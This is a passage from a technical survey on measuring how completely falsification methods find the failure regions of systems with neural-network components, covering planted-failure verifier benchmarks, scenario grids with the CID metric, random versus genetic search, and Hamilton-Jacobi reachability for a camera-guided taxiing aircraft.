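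A small error in failure probability doesn't guarantee high recall either. On the same problem, the grid was wrong about 1% of the domain, which could be equal to as much as a fifth of the unsafe volume, yet its failure probability was off by only 0.3%. Errors in unlikely regions barely affect the failure probability, and missed failures can cancel out false alarms elsewhere.

Moss and colleagues also ran an ablation in which they switched the three rules on and off. It comes closer to testing discovery because each run had only 90 tests. If the two squares are equal in size, 90 uniform draws would miss a given square about 10% of the time. The results are averages over five runs on the two squares.

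| Rules in use | Failure rate | Error in failure probability | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 4.4% | 4.4% | 97.95% |
| Boundary refinement | 41.1% | 93.7% | 95.98% |
| Failure sampling | 70.7% | 21.7% | 96.04% |
| Exploration and boundary | 18.9% | 18.5% | 98.01% |
| Boundary and failure sampling | 43.6% | 24.8% | 96.47% |
| Exploration and failure sampling | 31.8% | 10.1% | 97.61% |
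| All three | 29.8% | 3.6% | 97.77% |

A model that predicted no failures would score about 95% agreement here. Failure sampling alone beats that by only about one point, even though 71% of its tests found failures. Exploration alone has by far the lowest failure rate, but its agreement score guarantees a recall of at least about 60%, compared with about 20% for failure sampling. Boundary refinement alone has the largest error in failure probability, at 94%, which would be consistent with a model that had found only the less likely square. Moss and colleagues explain that boundary refinement needs to be combined with exploration because otherwise it keeps sampling around a single failure region.

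The method needs only pass-or-fail results, but graded results seem to help it. In a variant of the third problem, the system returned a value showing how far each point was from the failure threshold, much as robustness does, and agreement after 999 tests was 99.98%. The variant also made all inputs equally likely, which may explain part of the gain.

Moss and colleagues then applied the method to a neural network that detects runways in camera images. They varied the glide slope from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles, and counted a test as a failure if the network missed the runway. Of 999 tests, 571 failed, in several separate regions, and the estimated failure probability was 0.58%. At that rate, plain sampling would have found about six failures. But nobody knew the detector's true failure regions or failure probability, so the results can't be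 checked for accuracy or for missed regions. The detector is also only one component of a landing system, and the tests didn't run it in a closed loop.

### Failures hidden inside trained networks

The unsafe regions in all three formula problems are wide enough for ordinary sampling to hit. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) instead uses neural networks trained to contain failures that are as hard to find as possible. It tests verifiers, which are programs that try to prove that a network gives the right output for every input in a region. A verifier has a bug if it reports a proof for a region that contains a known failure.

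Verifiers usually begin with an attack, a quick search for a wrong output, and attempt a proof only if the attack finds nothing. The attack serves as a falsifier, but the usual kind follows the network's gradients, so it isn't black-box.

False proofs are hard to catch with ordinary benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes an image-classifier benchmark whose creators removed every test image for which an attack had found a failure, and acknowledges that this benchmark may not expose verifiers that report false proofs.

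The networks in SoundnessBench are small two-class classifiers that take 10, 25 or 75 numbers as input. Each test case is an example input plus a box around it, within which the class should not change. For ten examples per network, Zhou and colleagues picked a random point close to a corner of the box and trained the network to give the wrong class there. At the same time, they repeatedly attacked the network and trained it to give the right class wherever the attack succeeded. Because these aims conflict, they required only a slight error at the planted point and kept retraining on the results of several hundred earlier attacks.

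All 260 planted points, across 26 networks, were real failures after training. Zhou and colleagues then attacked each box with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. These searches found no failure in 206 of the boxes, or 79%. They missed failures more often in larger boxes. Six network designs were tested with two box sizes, which let each input change by up to 0.2 or up to 0.5. The attacks found no failure in 63 of 100 smaller boxes and 94 of 100 larger ones.

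On two networks, Zhou and colleagues also measured the distance from the planted points to the nearest correctly classified input, which averaged about 0.00026 on one network and 0.00073 on the other. The first network has 25 inputs, each of which can change by up to 0.5. A cube extending 0.00026 in every direction around the planted point would fill about 10⁻⁸² of the box of allowed inputs, so random search has almost no chance of hitting it. With two inputs, the same cube would fill about 3 in 10 million of the box, and random search would need under four million draws on average. The failure region may be larger than this cube, because the distance is only to the nearest correctly classified input.

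Verifiers found few of the survivors. On most network designs, most verifiers falsified none of the boxes within their 100-second limit. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, reached the highest average for any design, 65%, by splitting the input box into smaller and smaller pieces. That average covers two networks, one of which had only one surviving point. Across both networks, α,β-CROWN falsified four of eleven boxes. When it split on the network's internal activations instead, it falsified none of them.

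Some verifiers also reported regions as safe that contain known failures. The 2023 version of Marabou returned "verified" for 19 of 20 boxes with known failures on two small transformer networks. α,β-CROWN and another verifier, NeuralSAT, made the same kind of error on networks with average pooling because of a bug, since fixed, in a library they share. Such errors can distort recall when a verifier's output serves as the reference set. Failures in a region wrongly marked as safe are missing from that set, so they are not counted if a falsifier finds them, and its recall can look higher than it is. Simulating points from the regions marked as safe would catch some of these errors.

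### What designed failures can and cannot measure

Zhou and colleagues used the same family of attacks in training, so the failures that remained were the ones this kind of search is bad at finding. The 79% therefore does not show what share of failures attacks usually miss. Zhou and colleagues then kept only the 206 survivors, so those attacks have zero recall on the finished benchmark by construction. A different falsifier could still get a meaningful score on it.

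Even that score would be incomplete, because the benchmark supplies known failing points but doesn't map all the failures around them. If a falsifier returned a failure elsewhere in the box, nobody could say what share of the total it had found. Complete maps do exist for the formula problems and for a benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that turns logical formulas into small ReLU networks. Each input stands for a true-or-false variable, and an input counts as a failure only if every value is exactly 0 or 1 and the assignment makes the formula true. A formula with 20 variables has about a million assignments, so a program can list every failure and compute recall by count. However, these failures are isolated points with no volume, which makes the test very unlike a physical system.

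The main weakness of all these designs is the shape of their failure regions. Squares and ellipses suit a Gaussian process that assumes nearby points behave alike. Moss and colleagues modeled their first problem on the failure region they had observed in the runway detector, but the copy could not reflect any region their search had missed. SoundnessBench has the opposite bias, because its failures were hidden on purpose. Hiding them took more than ordinary adversarial training. When Zhou and colleagues trained that way, against only the latest attack, none of the planted points on the four networks they tried ended up hidden. This result doesn't show how often narrow failures arise by accident, because nobody looked for accidental ones.

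Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* that attacks often expose failures quickly, and that proving a safe region safe is the harder test. They construct networks with regions that provably contain no failures. In one construction, they compute the exact distance r* from an input to the nearest input that the network misclassifies, then draw a box around the first input with a radius slightly smaller than r*. A box with a radius slightly larger than r* would contain a small failure region at a known place. Because training produced that region, using it would answer much of the objection about artificial shapes, at least for networks small enough for the exact computation.

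None of these networks controls a system, and a planted failure is harder to use in a closed loop. A designer can choose a state where the controller outputs the wrong action, but that doesn't determine the unsafe set. The controller may recover at the next step, in which case no run fails. If it doesn't recover, every initial state whose run passes through the chosen state is also unsafe, just as the one faulty strip in the ReLU example produced copies elsewhere. Scoring a falsifier's recall requires computing those initial states first.

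## Exhaustive grids over test scenarios

The most direct way to find those initial states is to run one simulation from every point of a grid over the state space and use the failing points as the reference set. The same method works for scenarios, where the grid covers settings such as a car's speed and when a pedestrian steps into the road.

In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) built a reference set of this kind for an automated valet-parking system. They used it to compare three guided searches with random search, and random search covered the failures best.

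### A parking car and a pedestrian

In the scenario, a car drives itself to a parking space while a pedestrian comes out from behind an object and crosses its path. Three numbers define each variant: the car's speed (0.3 to 3 m/s), the pedestrian's speed (0.5 to 2 m/s) and the time at which the pedestrian starts walking (0 to 5 seconds). The system consists of a lidar-based object detector, a path planner and a path follower, and runs in a closed loop with a simulator. Sorokin and colleagues class it as a system that uses deep learning, but nothing in their description suggests that the planner or the path follower was trained. Results from it are therefore weaker evidence about learned controllers than results from a network that steers the car itself would be.

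Each simulation returns two values. The first is a score for how close the pedestrian came to the car, with extra weight on positions in front of it, and the second is the car's speed at that moment. A simulation fails if both values exceed their thresholds. The broad criterion requires a closeness score above 0.7 and a speed above 1 m/s, the medium criterion 0.8 and 2 m/s, and the strict criterion 0.9 and 2 m/s.

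The grid has 25 values for each of the three inputs, so it took 25³ = 15,625 simulations. Sorokin and colleagues give the total time as 43 hours in one place and 86.8 hours in another, or about 10 or 20 seconds per simulation. Of the grid points, 558 (3.6%) fail under the broad criterion, 90 (0.6%) under the medium one, and 62 (0.4%) under the strict one.

They repeated the comparison on a classifier of handwritten digits, which has no closed loop. The searches distorted images of the digit 5, and a test failed if the network's confidence in some other digit exceeded its confidence in 5 by more than 0.5, 0.7 or 0.95. The grid had 1,000 points, and between 18% and 27% of them failed.

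### Coverage inverted distance

Sorokin and colleagues score a search by its coverage inverted distance (CID). For every failing grid point, they measure the distance to the nearest failure that the search found, then take the average. If Z is the reference set and A is the set of failures found, then

CID(A, Z) = (1/|Z|) × the sum, over all z in Z, of the distance from z to the nearest point in A.

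A lower CID is better, and zero means that the search found every reference point exactly. In an illustration with two failure regions in a unit square, finding a handful of failures in each region gives a CID of 0.163. Finding several in one region and none in the other gives 0.237, and finding many spread over both gives 0.084. Missing a region raises the CID, and raises it more if the region is large or far from the nearest failure found.

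CID is not a share, but it does imply a minimum recall. Few reference points can be far from every find if the average distance is small, so

share of Z within distance r of a find ≥ 1 − CID/r.

For example, a CID of 0.073 means that at least 76% of the failing grid points lie within 0.3 of a failure the search found, compared with at least 23% for a CID of 0.231. The true shares may be much higher.

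CID is undefined when a search finds nothing. It also depends on units, because the distance combines metres per second with seconds. Sorokin and colleagues do not mention rescaling the inputs, and without rescaling, the pedestrian's start time would count for more than either speed. CID averages over the reference set, so searches with different numbers of finds are comparable. Sorokin and colleagues describe it as unaffected by the number of tests found, but an extra find can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, so a larger budget still helps.

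An earlier score gives recall directly. *Optimizing coverage of simulated driving scenarios for the autonomous vehicle* (Nabhan, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2019) counts a failing grid point as discovered if the search found a failure within a fixed distance of it, which is the ball rule applied to a list of points. The system tested is a car following another car, and five inputs describe how the front car drives and how far ahead it starts. The search uses a model that takes little compute to run to propose failures as far as possible from the known ones, then checks each proposal. With inputs scaled to between 0 and 1, it discovered 95% of the failing points at a distance of 0.3, after an average of 721 simulations. At a distance of 0.15, it discovered 89% after 6,186.

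The 95% may be easy to match by chance. In five dimensions, a ball of radius 0.3 fills about 1.3% of the unit cube, so 721 random draws would put about nine points in each ball that lies fully inside the cube. Nearly half of the grid failed, so many of those points would be failures. A ball of radius 0.15 would get only two or three of 6,186 draws, so the 89% is harder to match by chance. Nabhan and colleagues report no random baseline for either figure.

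Their reference set also comes from a neural network rather than the simulator. One simulation took five minutes, so they trained the network on 19,992 simulations and used it for both the search and the 100,000-point grid. It predicted about 96% of held-out results correctly. If it missed a small failure region, that region would be absent from both the search and the grid, so the measured recall would not reflect the omission.

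### Random search against three guided searches

Sorokin and colleagues tested NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that handles several objectives. The two objectives here are to reduce the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian and to increase the car's speed at that point. One scenario dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. NSGA-II keeps a population of 40 scenarios, favours those that few others dominate, and combines and mutates them to produce the next generation.

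The diversified version, NSGA-II-D, adds distance to earlier tests as a third objective and replaces the most dominated scenarios with random ones in each generation. OMOPSO is a particle swarm method that treats scenarios as particles and steers them towards the best trade-offs found so far.

Each method ran ten times on the parking system, with 2,000 simulations per run. The table gives the average CID and its standard deviation, using all failures found during a run, not only those in the last generation.

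| Criterion | NSGA-II | NSGA-II-D | OMOPSO | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.231 ± 0.055 | 0.153 ± 0.026 | 0.106 ± 0.029 | 0.073 ± 0.004 |
| Medium | 0.338 ± 0.155 | 0.243 ± 0.122 | 0.326 ± 0.216 | 0.171 ± 0.035 |
| Strict | 0.438 ± 0.225 | 0.313 ± 0.136 | 0.451 ± 0.260 | 0.272 ± 0.140 |

Random search has the best average in every row. Under the broad criterion, each of its ten runs scored better than every run of every guided search. Under the strict criterion, a random search run beat an NSGA-II run in 77% of pairings, a difference that was not statistically significant, and beat an NSGA-II-D run in only 61%.

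Counting failures gives the opposite impression. In one run under the broad criterion, NSGA-II found 429 failures and random search found 89, but NSGA-II's failures were close together and missed much of the unsafe set. OMOPSO's 57 failures were more spread out. In one run under the strict criterion, NSGA-II found 111 failures, NSGA-II-D found 69, random search found 10 and OMOPSO found 5.

On the digit classifier, where each run had 1,000 evaluations, random search was significantly better than all three guided searches under all three criteria. Sorokin and colleagues summarise the results for NSGA-II and OMOPSO as 11 wins under 12 failure definitions. There are only six definitions, each tested with both algorithms, so the 12 results are not fully independent.

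Random search's advantage over NSGA-II narrows as failures become rarer. Its average CID is 68% lower than NSGA-II's under the broad criterion, 49% lower under the medium one and 38% lower under the strict one. If only 0.01% of scenarios failed, 2,000 random draws would have an 18% chance of finding any failures. A guided search that reached the failing region would outperform random search even if its finds were tightly clustered. The study therefore supports random search when at least a few scenarios in a thousand fail, but provides little evidence about much rarer failures.

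Diversification improved NSGA-II but did not make it better than random search. Under the medium criterion, NSGA-II scores 0.338 and random search 0.171, where lower is better. The diversified version, NSGA-II-D, scores 0.243, which closes 57% of the gap. It closes 49% under the broad criterion and 75% under the strict one, for an average of about 60%. On the digit classifier, Sorokin and colleagues report 43.7%, and the average over the two systems is 52.1%. The largest improvement came under the strict criterion, where ten runs were too few to separate NSGA-II-D from either NSGA-II or random search.

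*Dynasto* (2026) reports a similar result, though it measures the variety of failures without a reference set. It compares a genetic algorithm with random search for choosing the starting conditions of driving tests. The genetic algorithm found slightly more clusters of failures on average, but the difference was not significant.

### The Pareto front argument

Sorokin and colleagues argue that Pareto-based searches have poor coverage because they look for the Pareto front, the set of objective values achieved by scenarios that no other scenario dominates. With two objectives, the front is at most a curve, because moving along it means giving up some of one objective to gain more of the other. The failure criterion, however, defines a whole region, such as every combination of closeness above 0.7 and speed above 1 m/s. In general, with m objectives, the front has at most m − 1 dimensions,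 while the failing region has m.

They make the same claim about the inputs. If no input or objective is redundant, the failing scenarios fill a region with as many dimensions as there are inputs, while the Pareto-optimal scenarios form a set with at least one dimension fewer. On the parking system, the Pareto-optimal set is at most a surface inside a solid region, so a search that converges on it will leave the rest of the region unexplored.

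For example, suppose the failure region is a square with sides of length 1, and a search places all its finds on a line through the middle, parallel to one side. The average distance from a point in the square to that line is 0.25, so CID can't fall below 0.25 however many finds the search adds along the line. Five random points in the square give about the same CID on average, and a hundred give about 0.05.

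But a search's score depends on how far the failures it finds are from the rest of the region, so having fewer dimensions is not enough to explain a poor score. Any finite list of tests has zero dimensions, including the list from a random search. If the region is a thin band around the front, a search that stays on the front can score well. The Pareto-optimal set also may not have fewer dimensions than the region. If the objectives were flat, so that every failing scenario had the same closeness and speed, none would dominate another and the set could fill the entire region.

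The argument also applies only to where a search ends up, while the reported scores include failures from every generation. A Pareto-based search can pass through much of the failure region before reaching the front, and the argument doesn't limit how much. NSGA-II's tight clusters are consistent with the argument, but also with a search that settled on a small part of the front. The argument is even weaker for NSGA-II-D, because its third objective changes as the record of earlier tests grows. The front therefore moves, and over many generations a moving surface can sweep through a solid region.

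The argument covers only searches that rank tests by Pareto dominance. A search that minimises a single robustness value has the same problem more severely, because the lowest value usually occurs at a single point. Searches for the boundary between passing and failing differ because, although a boundary also has one dimension fewer than the region it encloses, an accurate outline is enough to identify the failing points inside it. CID barely reflects this. A perfect outline of the unit square scores 0.167, about the same as eleven random points, while a metric that fits a model to the results could give the outline full recall.

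Finding a first failure is an easier task, and the guided searches did better at it. NSGA-II found its first failure in iteration 1.5 on average under the broad criterion, 4.5 under the medium one and 3.4 under the strict one, compared with 5, 7 and 10 for random search. A search completes this task once it follows falling robustness into a failure region. To cover the unsafe set, it must then leave that region, often through scenarios that score worse on its own objectives.

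The size of this advantage is uncertain because Sorokin and colleagues do not say how many simulations each iteration of random search includes. If it includes 40, like a generation of NSGA-II, random search should usually find a failure under the broad criterion in the first or second iteration, not the fifth. Under the medium criterion, OMOPSO took 7.4 iterations, slightly more than random search.

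### When the front is the target

NSGA-II does much better when the score counts only Pareto-optimal cases. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) uses it to search for combinations of input changes that make a neural network perform worse. Each combination sets each of four kinds of change, such as noise, blur, brightness and pixelation, to one of six levels, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. Arif and colleagues evaluated all of them on one image classifier, one paraphrase detector and two sets of programming tasks. None of these systems runs in a closed loop.

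Arif and colleagues looked for combinations that reduce performance sharply while keeping the inputs similar to the originals. They used two similarity measures for each of four benchmarks, which gives eight test cases, and the Pareto front contains between 12 and 30 of the 1,296 combinations. Because they evaluated every combination, they know the front exactly, and they plot the share of it that each search has found as the number of evaluated combinations grows. This share is recall by count of the Pareto-optimal combinations, not of all failures. Many other combinations also reduce performance, but missing them does not lower a search's recall.

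The area under the recall curve is 1 for a search that finds the whole front at once and about 0.5 for random order. Across the eight cases, NSGA-II scored between 0.646 and 0.730, and random search scored between 0.490 and 0.526. This result does not contradict NSGA-II's failure on the parking system, because the front there was only a small part of what the score counted.

Even on its own target, NSGA-II had the highest area in only three of the eight cases. A greedy search or a genetic algorithm with a single combined objective did best in the other five. NSGA-II also had to evaluate between 35.8% and 89.3% of all combinations to find the entire front. Evaluating combinations in random order takes between 92% and 97% of them on average to find all of a front this size, so in the worst case NSGA-II needed only slightly fewer evaluations.

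The comparison also favours NSGA-II in one respect. Arif and colleagues tried 64 settings for NSGA-II on these same benchmarks and kept the one that most often recovered the full front. They used the same setting for the single-objective genetic algorithm without tuning it separately. Nobody could choose a setting this way on a new problem, where the front is unknown.

Searching only for the largest loss of performance gave areas between 0.185 and 0.384, well below random order. Such a search favors combinations that ruin the input, so it reaches the useful trade-offs late. A falsifier that seeks only the most severe failure may also be slow to find milder ones, though the experiment did not measure recall of all failures.

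### A learned planner in five dimensions

*Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tu, Suo and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to measuring recall on a learned controller. It tests PLT, a learnable driving planner, in a closed-loop simulator on ten types of scenario, including vehicles cutting in and merging. Each type has five inputs. A run fails if the vehicle comes within a metre of a collision.

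Tu and colleagues built the reference set by running a fine grid over each scenario type and filling the gaps by linear interpolation. They then gave each test method 1,000 tests and had it predict which parts of the space fail. They measured each method's "error recall", the share of the failing volume that it predicted correctly, which is recall by volume under the model rule.

A coarse grid had an error recall of 25.0%, while Tu and colleagues' method, GUARD, reached 58.9%. The grid divided each input's range into four, making 1,024 cells. It tested one point in each of 1,000 cells and applied the result to the whole cell. GUARD fits a Gaussian process to the safety distance and, after 200 exploratory tests, chooses points where its prediction is uncertain or that are close to the predicted boundary. The grid also did well with one or two inputs, because the same number of tests allowed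 much smaller cells.

They also replaced GUARD's rule for choosing tests with three standard rules that search for the lowest safety distance. Error recall fell modestly, to between 49.0% and 52.4%, and varied widely between runs. Searching for the worst failures therefore need not greatly reduce recall if a model then predicts the surrounding region. On the parking system, CID did not count such predictions.

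Tu and colleagues do not report the precision of the predicted failures, so the recall is hard to judge. They also assume that the safety distance changes smoothly, both in GUARD and in the interpolation used to build the reference set, so missing a narrow failure between grid points would not lower GUARD's measured recall.

### What falls between the points

Take a strip of failures that crosses one input's range and extends across all the others, such as every scenario in which the car's speed lies in a narrow interval. Let the strip have width w and the grid have spacing h, both as shares of the input's range. If h is no larger than w, the grid must hit the strip. If h is larger, the result depends on where the strip lies between two grid values, and if every position is equally likely, then

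probability that the grid hits the strip = w/h.

With 25 values per input, the parking grid has a spacing of 1/24 of each range, so it would have a 24% chance of hitting a strip that spans 1% of an input's range. As with the shifted grid in the ReLU example, moving every grid point by less than one step could change whether the strip appears in the reference set.

A finer grid removes this risk, but the number of points grows roughly as (1/h)^d, where d is the number of inputs. A spacing of 1% needs 101 values per input, or about 1.03 million simulations for the parking system. Run one after another at 10 to 20 seconds each, they would take four to eight months. With three more inputs, the original 15,625 simulations would cover only five values per input, and the chance of hitting the 1% strip would fall to 4%. Nabhan and colleagues calculate that a grid with steps of 0.1 for their car-following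 system would need 3,865,224 scenarios when road type and vehicle type also vary, which would take about 37 years to simulate at five minutes each.

Random sampling is much better at hitting such a strip. A grid with 25 values per input tests only 25 different car speeds, however many points it has, while 1,000 random draws test 1,000 different speeds and have only about a 0.004% chance of all missing the 1% strip. The grid is better at hitting a small cube of failures. If the cube's side equals the grid spacing, the grid always hits it, while the same number of random draws hits it about 63% of the time. A reference set could therefore combine a grid with points that don't line up along the axes.

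Sorokin and colleagues built some of their reference sets by furthest-point sampling, which places each new point as far as possible from the earlier ones. Random search kept the best average under all three criteria with two sizes of furthest-point set and three sizes of grid. The scores varied more between reference sets when failures were rare. Under the strict criterion, random search's CID was 0.382 with a 1,000-point grid, 0.497 with 1,000 furthest points and 0.272 with the full grid. If 0.4% of points fail, a 1,000-point reference set contains only about four failures.

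They prove that the error in CID shrinks in proportion to the grid spacing, provided that every separate failure region contains at least one reference point. They acknowledge that they could not verify this condition. Stable scores on finer grids don't establish it, because all of those grids could miss a very thin region. They also argue that a change of less than 0.075 m/s in the pedestrian's speed is unlikely to affect the system, and their grid spacing for that speed is finer than this. They make no such argument for the car's speed or for the start time, whose grid values are about 0.2 seconds apart.

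Testing only the most dangerous scenarios also can't replace testing the whole grid, because a car that passes them may still fail easier ones. According to *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), assuming otherwise requires autopilots to choose their actions consistently based on how critical the situation is, which they generally don't do.

A bound on how fast robustness changes would give the missing guarantee. Suppose robustness changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. If a test passes with robustness r, every point within distance r/L also passes. If it fails with robustness −r, every point within that distance also fails. In a d-dimensional grid with spacing h, every point is within h√d/2 of a grid point. If every test has robustness above Lh√d/2, there are therefore no failures anywhere. Otherwise, the tests divide the space into proven passes, proven failures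 and an undecided remainder, and only the remainder needs a finer grid. This gives the inner and outer bounds on the unsafe set that a sampled reference set lacks.

It is hard to find an L that is both valid and small enough to be useful. In the ReLU example, the steepest part of the controller multiplies small differences by 92.9 in one step. Even for runs of a single step, a grid with spacing 0.02 would need a robustness of at least 0.93 to rule out failures between neighbouring points, so it could clear only the starts below about 0.07. With a separate bound for each piece of the controller, a single test at 0 would clear every start below 0.59, but computing those bounds requires access to the network's weights. Estimating L from black-box tests does not help, because the estimate leaves out the slope of any narrow spike that the tests miss.

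The bound gets looser as runs get longer, because if one step can multiply a difference by k, then T steps can multiply it by up to k^T. A collision or a sudden change of driving mode may leave no finite bound.

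## Reachability computations of the unsafe set

A grid of full simulations repeats a lot of work, because runs from different starting states often pass through nearly the same states. Reachability analysis avoids this by working backwards from the forbidden region, one time step at a time, to find every state from which the closed loop reaches that region. These states form the backward reachable tube (BRT). For a fixed controller with no disturbances, the BRT is the unsafe set of starting states for a chosen time limit.

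### Working backwards from the forbidden region

The computation needs a function l(x), the signed distance from state x to the forbidden region, which is positive outside the region and negative inside. If an aircraft must stay within 10 metres of a runway's centreline, l(x) is 10 minus its distance from the centreline. The value V(x, t) is the smallest l that a run in state x at time t reaches between then and the time limit T. This is the run's robustness, computed for every state at once. The states where V is zero or less make up the BRT.

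At the time limit the state has no time left to move, so V(x, T) = l(x). One step of length Δt earlier, the controller's command moves the state from x to x', which gives

V(x, t) = the smaller of l(x) and V(x', t + Δt).

Either the run is already at its worst point, or the worst point lies ahead and is included in the value at x'. Repeating the update back to the start gives V for the whole period. As Δt shrinks towards zero, the update becomes a form of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation,

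min{∂V/∂t + ∇V · f(x, π(x)), l(x) − V} = 0,

where π(x) is the controller's command and f(x, π(x)) is the rate at which the state changes under it. In other uses of this equation, the solver also looks for the best command in each state. With a trained controller there is nothing to optimise, because the network's output is the command.

A computer stores V only at grid points, so the program has to interpolate when x' falls between them, as it usually does. The ReLU example shows how this affects the result. Its forbidden region is x > 1, so l(x) = 1 − x, and its grid has 48 points, from 0 to 0.94 in steps of 0.02. The first update gives the point 0.60 a value of −0.46, because its next state is 1.46. In the second update, 0.66 moves to 0.594, which lies between 0.58 (value 0.42) and 0.60 (value −0.46). Interpolation gives −0.196, so 0.66 joins the BRT. The next three updates add 0.74, 0.82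 and 0.92, and after that nothing changes.

Linear interpolation between the grid values turns these five points into five unsafe intervals, which contain all five strips, including the one near 0.667 that all 48 full simulations from the same starts missed. The program also queried the controller only 48 times in total, whereas full simulation queries it at every step of every run. But the intervals have a total length of 0.108, compared with 0.062 for the strips, so over 40% of the computed BRT is safe. The calculation correctly marks 0.66 as unsafe, but for the wrong reason, since it predicts a failure at step 2 and the real run fails at step 10.

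If the grid shifts by 0.01, the result is far worse, because the computed BRT is then empty. The grid points 0.59 and 0.61 now lie at the two edges of the controller's fault, where the faulty push is zero, so the controller shrinks x by 10% at every grid point. Full simulations from the same starts still hit two strips, because their later states fall between the grid points and some run into the fault.

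### A taxiing aircraft

*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) computes a backward reachable tube (BRT) for a simulated Cessna taxiing along a runway at 5 m/s. The aircraft's state consists of its distance from the centreline, its position along the runway and its heading error. The only learned part of the controller is a convolutional neural network that estimates the distance and heading error from a 360 × 200 pixel camera image. A hand-written formula converts these estimates into a turn rate. A run fails when the aircraft is 10 metres or more from the centreline.

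No formula gives the camera image in a given state, so most methods of proof can't be used. The grid computation still works because it uses the controller's command only at the grid points. Chakraborty and Bansal placed the aircraft at each point of a 101 × 101 × 101 grid in a flight simulator, rendered the image, and recorded the command that the network and control formula produced. They then solved the Hamilton-Jacobi equation on the same grid.

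They also computed the BRT of an ideal system, in which the same steering formula receives the true distance and heading. The ideal BRT lies entirely inside the actual one. An aircraft that starts close to the edge and points outwards leaves the runway even with perfect vision, so better vision would prevent only the failures outside the ideal BRT. A recall score should separate the two groups. Otherwise, a search could get credit for a large volume of failures at the runway's edge without finding any caused by the network.

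The BRT led Chakraborty and Bansal to several failures of the network:

- Near the edge of the runway, an outward-pointing camera sees little of the runway and the network's estimates are poor.
- The unsafe region is larger on the right of the centreline, because the camera is on the right wing and sees less of the runway from there.
- About 110 metres along the runway, the network mistakes a marking at the side for the centreline and steers the aircraft off the runway.
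- At 190 metres, some starts near the left edge are safe in the morning but fail at night, when the centreline is too dark to see.

The runway-marking failure is the most useful for judging a falsifier, because Chakraborty and Bansal traced its cause. When they covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied successfully from the same start. It also succeeded at night, when the marking was hard to see.

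### How often random search finds the marking

Random simulation needed an average of 145 runs to produce the runway-marking failure once. If the runs are independent, this suggests a chance of about 1/145, or 0.7%, per run. The probability that 100 runs all miss it is then

(1 − 1/145)^100 ≈ 0.50.

A search with 100 simulations would therefore miss this failure about half the time, and a search would need about 430 simulations to have a 95% chance of finding it. These figures are rough because Chakraborty and Bansal don't say how many searches the average is based on. A search that missed the marking could still report success, because it could find other failures near the runway's edge.

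The whole BRT analysis took about 6.5 hours, most of it spent rendering images and running the network. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a full run from every grid state would have taken 67.5 days. The analysis is faster because it renders one image per grid point, while a simulation renders a new image at every step. They report about 10⁵ runs at 6 seconds each, which comes to only 6.9 days. The exponent is probably a misprint, since the grid has 1,030,301 points and about 10⁶ runs would take 69 days.

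Random search still finds this failure faster, because 145 runs at 6 seconds each take less than 15 minutes. In 6.5 hours it could complete 3,900 runs and find the marking failure about 27 times. The BRT adds a map of the states that fail.

### Five dimensions and learned tubes

Chakraborty and Bansal's other system is a wheeled robot that drives through simulated offices. Its five state variables are two position coordinates, heading, speed and turning speed. A neural network takes the camera image and outputs a nearby point to drive to, and a conventional planner computes the path. Chakraborty and Bansal used a grid of about 24 million points to compute the set of states from which the robot reaches its goal without a collision, and they treated all other states as unsafe. This took about 6.5 days. Extrapolating from ten runs, they estimated that full simulations would have taken 11,000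 days.

The unsafe states revealed collisions with table corners and chair legs, attempts to squeeze through gaps that were too narrow, and a glass door that the network treated as open space. A robot that never reaches its goal also counts as unsafe here, even if it never hits anything. If such runs exist, a falsifier that looks only for collisions could not reach 100% recall when measured against this set.

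Each extra dimension multiplies the size of the grid. A follow-up paper, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024), replaces the grid with a second neural network that takes a state, a time and the environmental conditions as inputs and outputs V. Training penalises the network wherever its output violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. The paper applies this method to the taxiing aircraft with a time limit of 10 seconds, three times of day and two kinds of cloud cover. The computation took about 15 hours, compared with about 19 hours for a grid and about 70 days for a million full simulations.

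For one runway, Chakraborty and colleagues report that the learned tube shows the same failures near the edges and the same asymmetry as the earlier grid. This agreement is reassuring, but a network that satisfies the equation closely at its training points can still be wrong between them. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) measures such errors on 40- and 80-dimensional test systems with known solutions, counting the states that a learned value function wrongly classes as safe and those it wrongly classes as unsafe. A falsifier's reference set needs both counts, because unsafe states classed as safe can inflate recall, as wrong proofs from a verifier can, and safe states classed as unsafe can make the falsifier appear to miss failures that don't exist.

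The follow-up also reports a kind of recall for a failure detector that runs while the aircraft is moving. This recall is the share of dangerous images that the detector flags, where the labels come from the learned tube. It doesn't measure how much of the unsafe set a search finds.

### Checking the BRT itself

The taxiing grid has points every 0.22 metres across the runway, every 1.5 metres along it and every 0.56 degrees of heading. As on the scenario grids, a band of misread images narrower than this spacing can fall between the points. A band 5 centimetres wide across the runway would have a 23% chance of containing a row of grid points. If it contained none, the BRT could omit the resulting failures, as happened with the shifted ReLU grid.

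A brief error probably matters less for the aircraft than in the ReLU example, where a single bad step can move the state by 0.86. At 5 m/s the aircraft crosses the 1.5-metre gap between grid points in 0.3 seconds, and it will often have time to correct its course after such a brief misreading. A misreading at a particular distance from the centreline is more worrying, because the aircraft can stay at that distance for much longer.

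Random simulation can check a BRT by testing whether runs that start inside it fail and runs that start outside it pass. If 3,000 random runs from outside all passed, at most about 0.1% of the outside states would be unsafe, at 95% confidence. These runs would take five hours at 6 seconds each. If the BRT also filled 10% of the state space and contained only unsafe states, it would cover at least 99% of the unsafe set, although it could still miss a separate region smaller than 0.1% of the space.

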